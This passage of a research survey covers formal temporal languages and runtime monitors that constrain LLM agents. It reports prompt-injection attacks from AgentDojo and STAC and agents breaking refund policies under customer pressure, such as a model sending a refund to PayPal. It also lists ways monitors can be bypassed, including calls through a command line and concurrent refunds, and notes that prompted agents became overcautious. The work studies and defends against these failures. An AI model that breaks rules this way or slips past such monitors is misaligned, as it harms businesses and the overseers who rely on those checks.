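Even Lean's vocabulary has gaps. AlphaProof did not attempt the IMO geometry problem because Mathlib lacked suitable support for olympiad-style geometry. The system had 180,000 TPU-days of compute, so this supports the view that missing vocabulary can limit a formal language whatever its users' resources.

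Lean's check is also exact from start to finish, because a proof is text and nothing has to be detected before Lean can check it. An automaton's check is equally exact only when its labels have been detected correctly. DeepMind runs the standard Lean program on every proof that AlphaProof finds and confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Neither language can guarantee that a statement means what its writer intended. DeepMind could tolerate mistranslations in training because it wanted AlphaProof to become good at proving things in general. For the competition, human experts wrote the statements. Telling a robot to bring coffee is more like the competition than the training, because a wrong formula makes the robot do the wrong thing.

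AlphaProof also had a large stock of existing tasks, which none of the temporal-logic experiments had. DeepMind could draw on a million problems that people had written for their own purposes, and AlphaProof could attempt all of them in the same environment. LTL2Action and DeepLTL trained on random temporal formulas. Software can generate such formulas without limit, but they only combine the few events of one small environment.

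Finally, people outside the field care about results in Lean. Mathematicians and the press already knew the IMO, so Google DeepMind (2024) could announce AlphaProof's result as a silver-medal performance. A proof is also useful to people who don't care how a computer found it. A 98% success rate in LetterWorld means little to people who don't know the benchmark, and they have no use for the trained policy.

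Lean nevertheless shares two advantages with the simulated gridworlds where reward machines are used. Software supplies every relevant fact without error, and an agent can return to any earlier position and try again. Hubert and colleagues compare theorem proving to a single-player game in a perfectly simulated environment. Deep learning's adoption of Lean therefore fits the event-vocabulary explanation, which predicts that formal languages will do well wherever the environment supplies exact facts.

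The comparison also weakens the claim that language-model training cannot accommodate formal languages, but only partly, because a Lean proof is a finished answer that a program can check. Lean and temporal logic differ in too many ways for this one comparison to show which difference mattered most.

### Conferences, authors and tools

Deep-learning researchers could easily have come across reward machines, because the 2018 paper that introduced them appeared at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. ICML also published LTL2Action in 2021, and ICLR, another leading conference, published DeepLTL in 2025. NeurIPS, the largest of the three, published Li and colleagues' 2024 work on reward machines with noisy labels. Papers on Lean provers appear at the same conferences. *Numina Fuse* cites examples from ICML and ICLR in 2026, and *LEAP* (2026) cites another, Goedel-Prover-V2, from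 ICLR.

Many authors also know both fields. Michael Littman, who co-wrote the 2021 theorem on LTL, is a well-known reinforcement-learning researcher. For *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) surveyed people at a 2023 symposium on LTLf in artificial intelligence. Respondents could name more than one main research area, and about 74% named AI, 39% formal methods and 21% machine learning. The communities overlap, but only five of these respondents worked in machine learning.

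The group of authors also looks small. Toro Icarte, Klassen and Li each co-wrote several of the main papers, from the first reward machines to Ground-Compose-Reinforce. This could mean that other researchers never heard of the idea, or that they knew of it and had no use for it.

Tools provide stronger evidence of separation. LTL2Action depends on Spot, a program from the verification community, and the usual reinforcement-learning libraries do not report events in the form a reward machine needs. Lean did not suit deep learning either, so DeepMind's engineers built a custom environment that could save and restore proof states and run many of them in parallel. They also compiled some of Mathlib's most-used tactics into C code, making some of them six times faster.

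Besides using Lean, DeepMind communicated directly with its users. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a thread in the Lean community's chat archive, Eric Wieser, one of AlphaProof's authors, answered questions. The archive also has a channel on machine learning. A laboratory that expected a large benefit could evidently work across the two fields.

Jothimurugan and colleagues argue for closer links between logic and learning in a 2025 overview from a conference on neuro-symbolic systems. They contend that a hand-written reward function mixes two jobs: stating what the agent should do and giving it signals that help it learn. A formula would state the task, and software could derive the learning signals from it. They also describe logical specifications as more intuitive than rewards, a testable claim about people.

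### How well people read temporal formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), one of the best-known studies, began after a talk in which a roboticist introduced LTL incorrectly. Neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of LTL noticed the mistake. The researchers ran four rounds of tests, using the first, with 90 students, to find good questions. In the later rounds, people translated short formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given run satisfied a formula. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later used similar tests with other groups and added LTLf.

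| Group | People | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a logic course, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers with some experience of LTL, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Students in the same logic course, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| Embedded-systems students before a lecture on LTL, 2022 | 31 | 48% | 66% |
| The same course after the lecture, 2022 | 24 | 39% | 63% |
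| Students in a course on LTLf and agents, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| The same course, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| People from the LTLf symposium, 2023 | 24 | 20% | 34% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. Writing formulas was harder than reading them in every group, and users need to write them to specify a task. Even people from a symposium devoted to LTLf got a third of their formulas wrong, although they had little time and received no introduction to the language's rules.

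"Until" caused many of the errors. The rule ¬commit U test, which the previous section used for "run the tests before committing", also requires the agent to run the tests at some point, so an agent that never tests breaks it even if it never commits. Many people assume that the second event need not happen. In *Little Tricky Logic*, half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 students in 2022 made this kind of mistake when translating formulas into English. People also leave out "always". Without it, a rule such as "if red is on, it is on again three steps later" applies only to the first step.

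Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested a harder skill. They showed 62 people a grid-based game of capture the flag and a set of rules for the blue team, written in signal temporal logic. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win the game. If not, they had to say whether the rules allowed the blue team to lose or were impossible to satisfy. Each person judged 30 cases, with the rules shown as the raw formula, an English version with one condition per line, or a decision tree.

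The participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rule sets were valid, so always answering "valid" would have been right about 50% of the time. Participants tended to approve rules whether or not the rules were sound, and they were especially likely to miss ways the blue team could lose. Those familiar with formal methods did slightly better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

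The format made no significant difference. Participants preferred the English version but were no more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the whole problem. Working out everything a set of rules permits is hard in any notation. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable to humans, and none had tested this on people other than their own authors.

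A follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), also titled *STL*, tested training through active learning, a standard teaching method. Average accuracy was 65%, and neither active learning nor active learning with feedback made a significant difference.

Better interfaces look more promising. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a tool that let people with no training in logic ask questions about an agent's behaviour. The tool expressed their questions in LTLf, and most participants could use it, although some ignored or misunderstood the constraints. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), users label example runs as right or wrong instead of writing a formula, and software eliminates every candidate formula that conflicts with a label.

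These studies show that temporal logic is difficult, but not that it is more difficult than ordinary reward code, because none of them asked people to read or write the same tasks in that form. Mistakes are easy to miss in reward code too. Programmers can run reward code and watch what the agent does, but they can do the same with a reward machine. And Lean spread even though it is harder to learn, with language models now writing much of the code.

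### Cause or result

Low use and separate communities can each cause the other. If few machine-learning researchers learn temporal logic, few will build convenient tools for it, which gives other researchers less reason to learn it. But researchers will also stay away if the languages offer little advantage, and the field will then look isolated even though isolation did not cause the low use.

The history of Lean favours the second account. Lean's community was at least as far from deep learning as the community behind formal task languages, but DeepMind adopted Lean once there was a large library to learn from, an exact way to check proofs, and a famous competition to enter. Reward machines did not spread far, even though they started closer to deep learning. They were introduced at a machine-learning conference, they work with ordinary Q-learning, and their inventors published their code.

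Separation may have made matters worse in smaller ways. A shared library of event detectors would help everyone, but no single group gains enough from building one, and a small field has few people to share the work. People built Mathlib before AlphaProof because they wanted formal mathematics for its own sake, but nobody had a comparable reason to label the events in hundreds of simulators.

Systems such as ARM-FM and RM-VLM now write reward machines from plain English, so researchers no longer have to learn the notation. This provides a clearer test of whether unfamiliarity kept people away. If it did, use should rise well beyond the groups that already work on these languages, even in environments where events remain hard to detect.

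## Temporal monitors for language-model agents

A temporal formula can also constrain an agent that somebody else has already trained. A runtime monitor reads a system's events as it runs and reports any broken rule. Runtime enforcement can also block or change an action before it takes effect. Neither requires changing the model, so a company can apply its own rules to a model it rents. Customer service is a common test case because shops and airlines already have written rules about the order of steps, such as "verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund".

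### Four tool calls and a two-state monitor

In LTLf, the refund rule is (¬refund U verified) ∨ G ¬refund, which means the agent either issues no refund until it has verified the customer or issues no refund at all. The second half is needed because "until" alone would require a verification in every conversation.

If software can block calls, a monitor for this rule needs only two states, "unverified" and "verified". It checks a refund before the call runs, but it counts a verification only after the lookup has returned a customer. Here is a run with four proposed calls:

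| Proposed call | State before | Decision | Result | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund order 17 | unverified | block | none | unverified |
| look up customer by email | unverified | allow | "user not found" | unverified |
| look up customer by corrected email | unverified | allow | customer 42 | verified |
| refund order 17 | verified | allow | refund issued | verified |

The monitor does the same job as the "has coffee" flag in the office grid. It records that the agent has verified somebody but not whom, so if customer 42 asks for a refund on a stranger's order, the monitor will allow it. To prevent this, the rule must compare data from different calls.

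### From the rule to a check in Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C whose rules can make such comparisons. They give a rule for viewing an order's details, which carries over to refunds like this:

∀t [ call(t) = refund(o) → ∃t′ < t ( call(t′) = find_user(e) ∧ output(t′) ≠ error ∧ output(t′) = owner(o) ) ]

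One rule might be that every refund of an order o must come after a successful lookup that returned the order's owner. The function owner(o) reads the owner from the shop's database, and the tool developers must write a small read-only function for each such fact. Agent-C's language has five templates (Before, After, Seq, Forall and Exists), which software translates into logic, so users don't write the quantifiers themselves.

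When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace of earlier calls and passes the trace and the rules to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a formula true. Z3 checks whether the run could continue in a way that satisfies every rule. If a refund is proposed before the required verification, no continuation can satisfy the rules, because any later verification would still come after the refund. Agent-C therefore rejects the call.

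Agent-C handles rules about the future differently. If the agent must close every file it opens, it can still follow that rule while a file is open, so Agent-C lets it continue and checks again when it tries to finish. The solver checks all the rules together, so if another rule forbids closing a particular file, Agent-C won't let the agent open it.

### Getting the model to produce a permitted call

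A rejection leaves the agent without an action. With an open model, Agent-C uses constrained generation, which controls the output as the model produces it. A grammar makes the output take the form of a tool call, and software checks the type of each argument. If the solver rejects the finished call, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name, makes the same violation less likely, and has the model generate again.

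Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities that this method needs. With their models, Agent-C discards the rejected call and sends the whole prompt again. With either method, it stops after a fixed number of attempts and puts an error message into the model's context, which may steer the next attempt. The solver only accepts or rejects calls, so the model has to produce any useful alternative.

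Deleting and regenerating part of a call works better than starting over. With Qwen3-8B, an open model, the agent completed 42% of retail tasks this way, compared with 37% with repeated prompts, and generated about 40% fewer tokens.

### What full conformance means

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which a second language model plays the customer. They used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and for each domain they wrote 17 more in which the customer tries to get something the rules forbid. With every model tested, agents using Agent-C followed the rules in 100% of runs. The table shows results for the ordinary tasks, and a task counts as completed only if the agent also obeyed the rules.

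| Model | Domain | Rules followed, no guard | Completed, no guard | Completed, AgentSpec | Completed, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | retail | 38% | 26% | 37% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | airline | 35% | 17% | 39% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail | 93% | 77% | not run | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70% | 42% | not run | 44% |
| GPT-5 | retail | 92% | 71% | not run | 74% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71% | 38% | not run | 43% |

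The guard mattered more when customers were trying to cheat. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the retail rules in only four of the 17 adversarial tasks and completed the harmful action in five, even though the rules were in its prompt. One customer wanted a refund sent to PayPal instead of the original credit card, and the model tried to send it there.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C releases leaves the trace compliant with its formulas, provided that no other process changes the shop's data in the meantime. A working implementation should therefore produce the 100% conformance figure whether or not the formulas capture the policy.

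A formula can miss part of the policy it encodes. The policy allows refunds to an existing gift card, but the printed condition only checks whether the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card", though another check may confirm that the card exists. Some rules require the customer's consent, which Kamath and colleagues record through an added tool called action_confirmed. The agent's own model appears to call that tool, so a model that misreads the customer could satisfy the formula without any consent. The proof covers only runs that end normally. If the agent stops with a duty outstanding, such as an unclosed file, Agent-C ends the run with an error.

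The completion rates are more informative, since no proof guarantees them. They roughly doubled for Qwen3-32B and rose by 1.5 to 5 points for the two commercial models. The guard increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds, while memory use barely changed.

### AgentSpec and contracts

AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, uses simpler rules, each with a trigger, a condition and an action. For example, a proposed refund might trigger a check that the customer is verified, and the software rejects the call if the check fails. In the tests by Kamath and colleagues, agents built on open models followed the rules in 65–86% of ordinary tasks with AgentSpec and 23–38% without a guard. AgentSpec's failures included unauthorised flight cancellations.

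These figures come from the developers of a competing system, who also translated the policies into AgentSpec's language, so the translation may have caused some failures. They did not run AgentSpec with the commercial models because it can't guarantee conformance. That is a poor reason to leave it out, since a guard without a guarantee might have done nearly as well with those models.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) use LTLf itself in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. Their system, ContrAgent, expresses each rule as a contract with two parts: an assumption about what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as valid authorisation data, and a guarantee about what the agent must then do. In their example, a refund needs prior approval and may not exceed $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent blocks the call and returns a short explanation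 to the model.

Researchers tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, which has procedures from seven customer-service domains and includes both permitted and forbidden tasks.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| no rules | 91% | 32% |
| rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

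Prompting made the agent too cautious, especially when there were many rules. On tasks with ten or more rules, the prompted agent completed only 18% of what the rules permitted, while ContrAgent never fell below 77% for any number of rules. ContrAgent added 0.135 seconds to a typical task of about two seconds. It also benefited from SOPBench supplying its procedures as precise trees of conditions, which Xiao and colleagues could compile directly. Few companies would have procedures in this form.

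### ProbGuard: predicting a violation

Some violations are unavoidable by the time a rule can detect them. For example, a rule against collisions can't save a car that is about to crash. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), from the same group as AgentSpec, therefore estimates the danger in advance.

ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. From recorded runs, it counts how often one combination of these facts follows another. In the paper's household example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step 31 times, which gives a probability of about 17%. These probabilities form a Markov chain. The safety rule is written in computation tree logic (CTL), a temporal logic that can refer to several possible futures at once. The usual rule, AG ¬unsafe, means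 that no possible future contains an unsafe state.

Software then calculates the probability that the run will stay safe from its current state. Suppose the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and this probability is 86%. If the user has set a minimum of 90%, ProbGuard adds a warning to the model's prompt. The model may ignore the warning, so this kind of intervention can't guarantee that the run stays safe.

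Wang and Wei report that warnings reduced a household agent's unsafe behaviour by 65%, while the agent completed 80% as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings. They also tested ProbGuard in seven scenarios with Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. ProbGuard predicted every violation, up to 15.84 seconds ahead with a threshold that caused no false alarms. In one scenario, the warning came only 0.01 seconds before the violation, too late to be useful.

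### Why the old obstacles shrink

Tool calls supply much of the event vocabulary, as in AgentLTL. Each call is a typed event with the tool's name and arguments in a fixed format, so noisy labels are mostly no longer a problem.

Developers still have to write some code to use temporal monitors with language-model agents. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, describes this work in unusual detail for AgenticRV, a system that connects existing monitors to agents. For one temporal monitor in an example application, he wrote 57 lines of code to turn events into propositions, 15 to classify reports and 76 to connect the monitor. ProbGuard needed 200–250 lines for each domain. Facts that appear only in ordinary text are still hard to detect. For example, Ferrando's test for leaked secrets searches for one fixed string.

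State explosion matters less because a monitor follows a single run and needs only the states that run reaches. ContrAgent rewrites the formula after each call, as LTL2Action did, so it never builds the full automaton. The time per call does not depend on the length of the run, and a check took about 0.16 milliseconds on a laptop.

Monitoring also doesn't require training a policy, so it needs no product state space, exploration or reward, and the 2021 theorem about learning LTL goals doesn't apply. A goal such as "eventually send a confirmation" remains open during the run, but when the session ends, the monitor can determine whether the agent sent one.

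ProbGuard is a partial exception because it has to learn its Markov chain, which brings back the old difficulty of learning from limited samples. Wang and Wei used only 30 recorded runs for each driving scenario and acknowledge that this is far too few for a formal guarantee.

### When blocking really prevents harm

Ferrando sets out what a monitor needs in order to be reliable. One condition concerns its input. Suppose two runs look identical to the monitor, but one breaks the rule and the other doesn't. No monitor can then give the right answer for both. In symbols, if obs(τ) is what the monitor sees of a run τ and b(τ) is the correct answer, then

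obs(τ) = obs(τ′) must imply b(τ) = b(τ′).

He tested this with an agent that needs approval before it can publish a report on an incident. The test included eight requests to publish, six of them unsafe. When the temporal monitor received the incident number for each approval, it made no mistakes in combination with a second monitor that checked the report's content. Without the incident numbers, the two monitors let through a report on incident B after an approval for incident A. When the temporal monitor could track calls to the publishing tool but not the approval tool, they blocked both safe reports. The two-state refund monitor fails the same condition, because its state doesn't include the customer's identity.

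Detecting a violation is not enough to prevent it. Ferrando proves that every completed action will obey the rule if four conditions hold:

- Every action with an effect passes through a point where software can block it.
- Checks and actions take place one at a time, so each check uses the true history.
- A mandatory check rejects every action that would break the rule, before the action runs.
- If the check rejects the action or fails to give an answer, the action does not run.

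Ordinary agents can easily break these conditions. An agent with access to a command line could send a refund request from a script, and a monitor attached to the refund tool would not detect it. If a customer may receive $50 in total and the agent sends two refunds of $30 at once, both may pass because each is checked before the other is paid. Some connections to agent software report events only after they happen, so a monitor can raise an alarm but can't prevent them.

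Ferrando also separates attempted actions from completed ones. The blocked refund at the start of the four-call run was an attempt that belongs in the audit record, but no money moved. A monitor for "the agent never requests an unapproved refund" would correctly mark the rule as broken from then on. If the software blocks every call while a rule is marked as broken, it will also reject the legitimate refund at the end of the run.

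That may be the right response to a suspected attack, but in customer service it usually isn't. The alternative is to check only whether the current call is permitted given what has been completed, as the two-state monitor does. Resetting the monitor after each rejection would be a mistake, because it could erase a valid approval or the record that someone withdrew one.

AgenticRV's tests are small. In the main one, a script made 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe. A temporal monitor and a content monitor each missed two of the six, but together they blocked all six without blocking any safe call. Only four runs used a language model to choose the actions, so the tests support the design but don't show how often real agents would make unsafe calls.

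### Verdicts as rewards

Blocking a call does not teach the agent to stop proposing it, but a monitor's verdict can also be used as a training signal, as it was in AgentLTL. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) studies such reward monitors in ordinary reinforcement learning. The basic version translates an LTLf formula into an automaton that gives a reward only in accepting states, so it is a simple reward machine.

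The new version measures how close a formula is to being satisfied. Each proposition has a value between 0 and 1. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "eventually" keeps the largest value so far, and "always" keeps the smallest so far. If an agent's closeness to the coffee is 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.5, the reward monitor for F coffee ("eventually coffee") outputs 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7, while the yes-or-no version outputs 0 each time.

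Adalat and Belardinelli compared the graded and yes-or-no versions with the environments' own handwritten rewards in 12 small simulated environments. Agents trained with the graded version scored higher on task completion than those trained with the yes-or-no version in every environment except Frozen Lake, a small gridworld, though often by very little. Agents trained with the handwritten rewards did better than those trained with the graded version in nine of the 12.

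None of the experiments involved a language model, and the gains may not carry over. A graded monitor can easily measure how close an agent is to a coffee machine, but a customer's identity is either verified or not. Most rules about the order of tool calls are similarly yes-or-no, so a graded monitor would add little information.

### Whether the same languages have come back

| System | Language for rules | Response to a problem |
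|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | trigger, condition and action | the action in the rule |
| Agent-C | first-order LTL without "next" | has the model generate another call |
| ContrAgent | LTLf with numerical conditions | blocks, redirects or alerts a person |
| ProbGuard | CTL with learned probabilities | adds a warning or stops the agent |
| AgenticRV | whatever the attached monitors use | allows, logs, blocks or replaces the call |

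Only ContrAgent uses essentially the same language as the gridworld research. Agent-C uses a language from the same family, but its rules can refer to data such as order numbers, whereas a propositional language would need a separate proposition for each case. None of the monitors uses reward machines, because software that permits or refuses actions doesn't need a reward.

Temporal monitors for language-model agents owe more to runtime verification, the field that checks running programs against specifications, than to reinforcement learning. Havelund and Roşu were generating monitors from temporal formulas by 2002. The newer monitors use temporal logic for its original purpose of checking programs, with a language-model agent as the program. Much of the work comes from researchers in software engineering, programming languages and verification, so it doesn't show that machine-learning researchers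 have changed their minds about formal languages.

There are few signs of commercial use. ContrAgent grew out of an open-source monitor by Sponsio Labs, a company where two of its three authors work. Invariant Guardrails, from Invariant Labs, can match patterns such as one call followed by another, but it doesn't use temporal logic. Xiao and colleagues point out that it has no formal semantics and doesn't check whether rules conflict. It is unclear whether the big commercial agent platforms offer temporal rules or only rules about single calls. The evaluations of all five systems used benchmarks, simulators or scripted workflows, so they provide little evidence of demand from paying customers.

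If a platform lets developers run code before each call, they can enforce the refund rule with one variable that records the verified customer, without a temporal language. A formal language becomes more useful when dozens of rules interact, because software can search them for conflicts before the agent starts. Companies may not have to learn the notation. When Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the English retail policy into formal rules, Qwen3-8B obeyed the policy in every run and completed as many tasks as it did with the handwritten rules.

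## What monitors catch and miss in recorded agent runs

The developers of the monitors in the last section mostly tested their rules on the benchmarks they had written them for. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, instead tested five general rules on attacks that other researchers had already recorded, and counted how many the rules would catch. They replayed the saved logs through MonPoly, an existing monitor, without running any agents. A replay can show when a rule would have raised an alarm, but not what the agent would have done if software had then blocked it.

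The main results come from two collections, AgentDojo and STAC. In AgentDojo, agents carry out tasks in banking, Slack, travel booking and an office workspace, while an attacker plants an instruction in an email or web page to redirect them to the attacker's goal. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless one at a time but end in a harmful step.

### Five rules about approval

All five rules have the same form: an agent may take a certain kind of risky action only if an approval came earlier. For destructive actions, the rule is

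G ∀a ( destructive(a) → ONCE approved(a) ),

where "ONCE φ" means that φ holds now or held at some earlier step. The language is metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). "First-order" means that a rule can refer to data such as a particular payee, as Agent-C's rules can. "Metric" means that operators can carry time limits, so ONCE[0,24] can stand for "within the last 24 hours".

The table shows how often each rule raised an alarm in AgentDojo's recordings of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A run can break several rules.

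| Actions that need approval | Examples | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroying something | delete, cancel | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| removing a protection | disable, unlock | 0% | 0% |
| moving money | transfer, pay | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| sending data out | send, share, upload | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| changing a device or setting | set, execute | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| any of the five | | 70.1% | 29.3% |

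### From tool names to events

To use MonPoly, the researchers had to write a function that labels calls as destructive or as approvals, based on words in the tool's name. One STAC chain consists of the calls search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. The function ignores the first two, which only read data, and labels confirm_for_deletion as an approval and delete as destructive. Because the approval comes first, MonPoly raises no alarm. These labels don't record what the approval was for, so any earlier approval in the same run is enough to prevent an alarm.

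The list of approval words included "ack", to match tools that acknowledge something, but "ack" also occurs in "slack". The software therefore treated 595 calls that added or removed Slack users as approvals, and each one suppressed every later alarm in its run. Correcting the mistake raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

The researchers also labelled 54 tool names by hand, and the corrected software agreed with them on 47. Even when every tool call has an exact name, someone has to decide what the names mean. Under other reasonable ways of sorting the tools, the detection rate ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and the share of benign runs flagged ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%.

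### Why most alarms would be false

In AgentDojo, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks, or 70.1%. In STAC, they flagged the harmful last step in 347 of 483 chains, or 71.8%. The other 136 chains ended in actions that none of the rules cover, such as editing a spam filter or a calendar. Two other monitoring programs also found 347 violations, which is good evidence that MonPoly applied the rules correctly but doesn't show whether the rules are good.

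In AgentDojo, 52.4% of successful attacks triggered an alarm before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, the only alarm came at that call. The user's own task, rather than the attack, may have triggered some of the early alarms, because an agent under attack is usually working on both.

STAC contains only attacks, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate. The rules flagged 36 of 123 benign runs from AgentDojo, or 29.3%. How much this matters depends on how common attacks are. If 1% of runs are successful attacks and the rest are benign, then out of 10,000 runs the monitor would flag 70 of the 100 attacks and about 2,900 of the 9,900 benign runs, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

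| Share of runs that are successful attacks | Real alarms per 10,000 runs | False alarms per 10,000 runs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | 2,924 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 70 | 2,898 | 2.4% |
| 10% | 701 | 2,634 | 21% |

When 1% of runs are attacks, the monitor must flag no more than about 0.7% of benign runs for half of its alarms to be real. AgentDojo's 123 benign runs are too few to establish a rate that low. Even if a monitor flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.4%, at 95% confidence.

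Results also varied widely between tasks. In banking, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of benign runs, which is not much better than raising an alarm every time. In travel booking, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs. Across recordings of 22 models, detection ranged from 48.4% to 91.7%, and the share of benign runs flagged ranged from 16.7% to 34.8%. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the five rules could help people choose which runs to review but should not be used to block actions automatically.

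Some harm can't be detected from the order of tool calls. The researchers also replayed R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that includes cases of leaked private information and unsafe advice. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. To recognise bad advice, a monitor would have to judge what the text means.

### Approvals that nobody recorded

None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo contains an approval event, so the condition "no approval came earlier" is always true and each rule reduces to "raise an alarm at every action of this type". Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts without any temporal logic.

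The false alarms are therefore real rule violations that MonPoly detected correctly, such as an agent paying a bill that nobody has approved. But in these recordings, breaking the rule is a poor sign of an attack, because ordinary users also ask agents to pay bills and send emails.

Better logging alone would not fix this, because an AgentDojo user sends only one message, at the start. The agent can't propose a payment and wait for approval. STAC's users send an average of 2.6 messages per chain, and 8.1% of the chains contain wording that clearly grants permission. But that wording comes before the harmful step, where it could affect the verdict, in only 0.6% of chains.

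Approvals are more common in recorded runs of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark used to test Agent-C. Its policies require the agent to ask before changing anything, and its simulated customers send about seven messages per run. In 52.5% of the 1,980 runs examined, the customer explicitly gave permission before the agent made a change, so the approval rules would often apply there. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure detection. A monitor would also need a reliable way to recognise approvals in ordinary sentences, because none of the benchmark's 26 tools records them.

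None of the three attack collections records the time of each event either. Rules with time limits can't be tested on them at all, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to demonstrate such rules. One rule allows an agent to export data only if the user has consented within the last 24 hours:

G ∀o ( export(o) → ONCE[0,24] consent(o) ).

If the user consents at hour 0, an export at hour 12 follows the rule and one at hour 48 breaks it. If the user consents again at hour 50, an export at hour 60 is allowed. MonPoly handled these cases correctly, but the logs were invented, so they don't measure how often real agents act on expired consent.

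### What more history adds

The recordings do contain some useful history, such as the accounts that a customer has paid before. Consider two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one, it pays an invoice from a supplier who already appears in the transactions. In the other, it sends money to an account that appears only in the text of an email. The sequence of tools is identical, but a rule can tell the runs apart if it compares the payee with the earlier results:

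G ∀p ( transfer(p) → ONCE known_payee(p) ).

The researchers wrote a similar rule for the workspace tasks. It raises an alarm when the agent emails someone who has not appeared in the user's contacts or calendar.

| Tasks | Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | no payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking | no payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
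| Workspace | nothing sent out without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace | no email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The payee rule cut the false alarm rate in banking from 44% to 24% and missed only a few more attacks, but that drop amounts to five fewer false alarms in 25 benign runs. Across 700 benign banking runs pooled from many models, the rule removed 75 false alarms, a reduction of about 11 percentage points. The recipient rule removed 37 in 1,376 workspace runs, or about 3 points.

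These gains are too small to solve the base-rate problem. If 1% of banking runs are successful attacks, the payee rule raises the share of alarms that are real from 1.8% to 2.9%. A user's first payment to a new supplier will still trigger the rule. Replacing the two general rules with their specific versions in the full set of five reduced the share of benign runs flagged across all AgentDojo tasks only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because the other three rules kept raising alarms.

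The improvement in detection comes from the extra data. As with the refund rule, ordinary code could make the same check. Kekatos and colleagues agree, and argue that MFOTL's advantage is a short, exact rule that people can audit and reuse with any monitor that supports the language.

### What a log would need to record

Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event:

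- the time, the session and who acted
- the tool, the type of action, the object it affects and the recipient
- the source of the data and how far that source can be trusted
- the approval that the action relies on, if any
- the state of the affected system before and after

Existing collections always record the tool and sometimes the object or recipient. A recipient is identified in 38.8% of AgentDojo runs and 58.4% of STAC runs. According to the researchers, the software that runs a benchmark has access to all twelve facts when an agent calls a tool, so recording them should take little effort. The benchmark must also give the user a chance to approve actions, or the approval field will stay empty.

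A rule that permits an action because of an earlier event is only as reliable as the record of that event, which is why the list includes the data's source and level of trust. In a test without an adversary, a rule that relies on untrustworthy records can score as well as a sound one.

### What happens to the task after a block

Even an accurate monitor is of limited use if the agent can't finish its task after an alarm. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents, 13 of them based on temporal logic. In the result they call the most consequential in the field, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

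This result comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench. The guard was the same language model as the agent, not a temporal monitor. It had a different prompt, which included the policy and asked it to accept or reject each proposed action. After a rejection, the agent received an explanation and could try again. If the guard rejected three attempts in a row, the system let the last one through. A separate program then checked the logs for violations.

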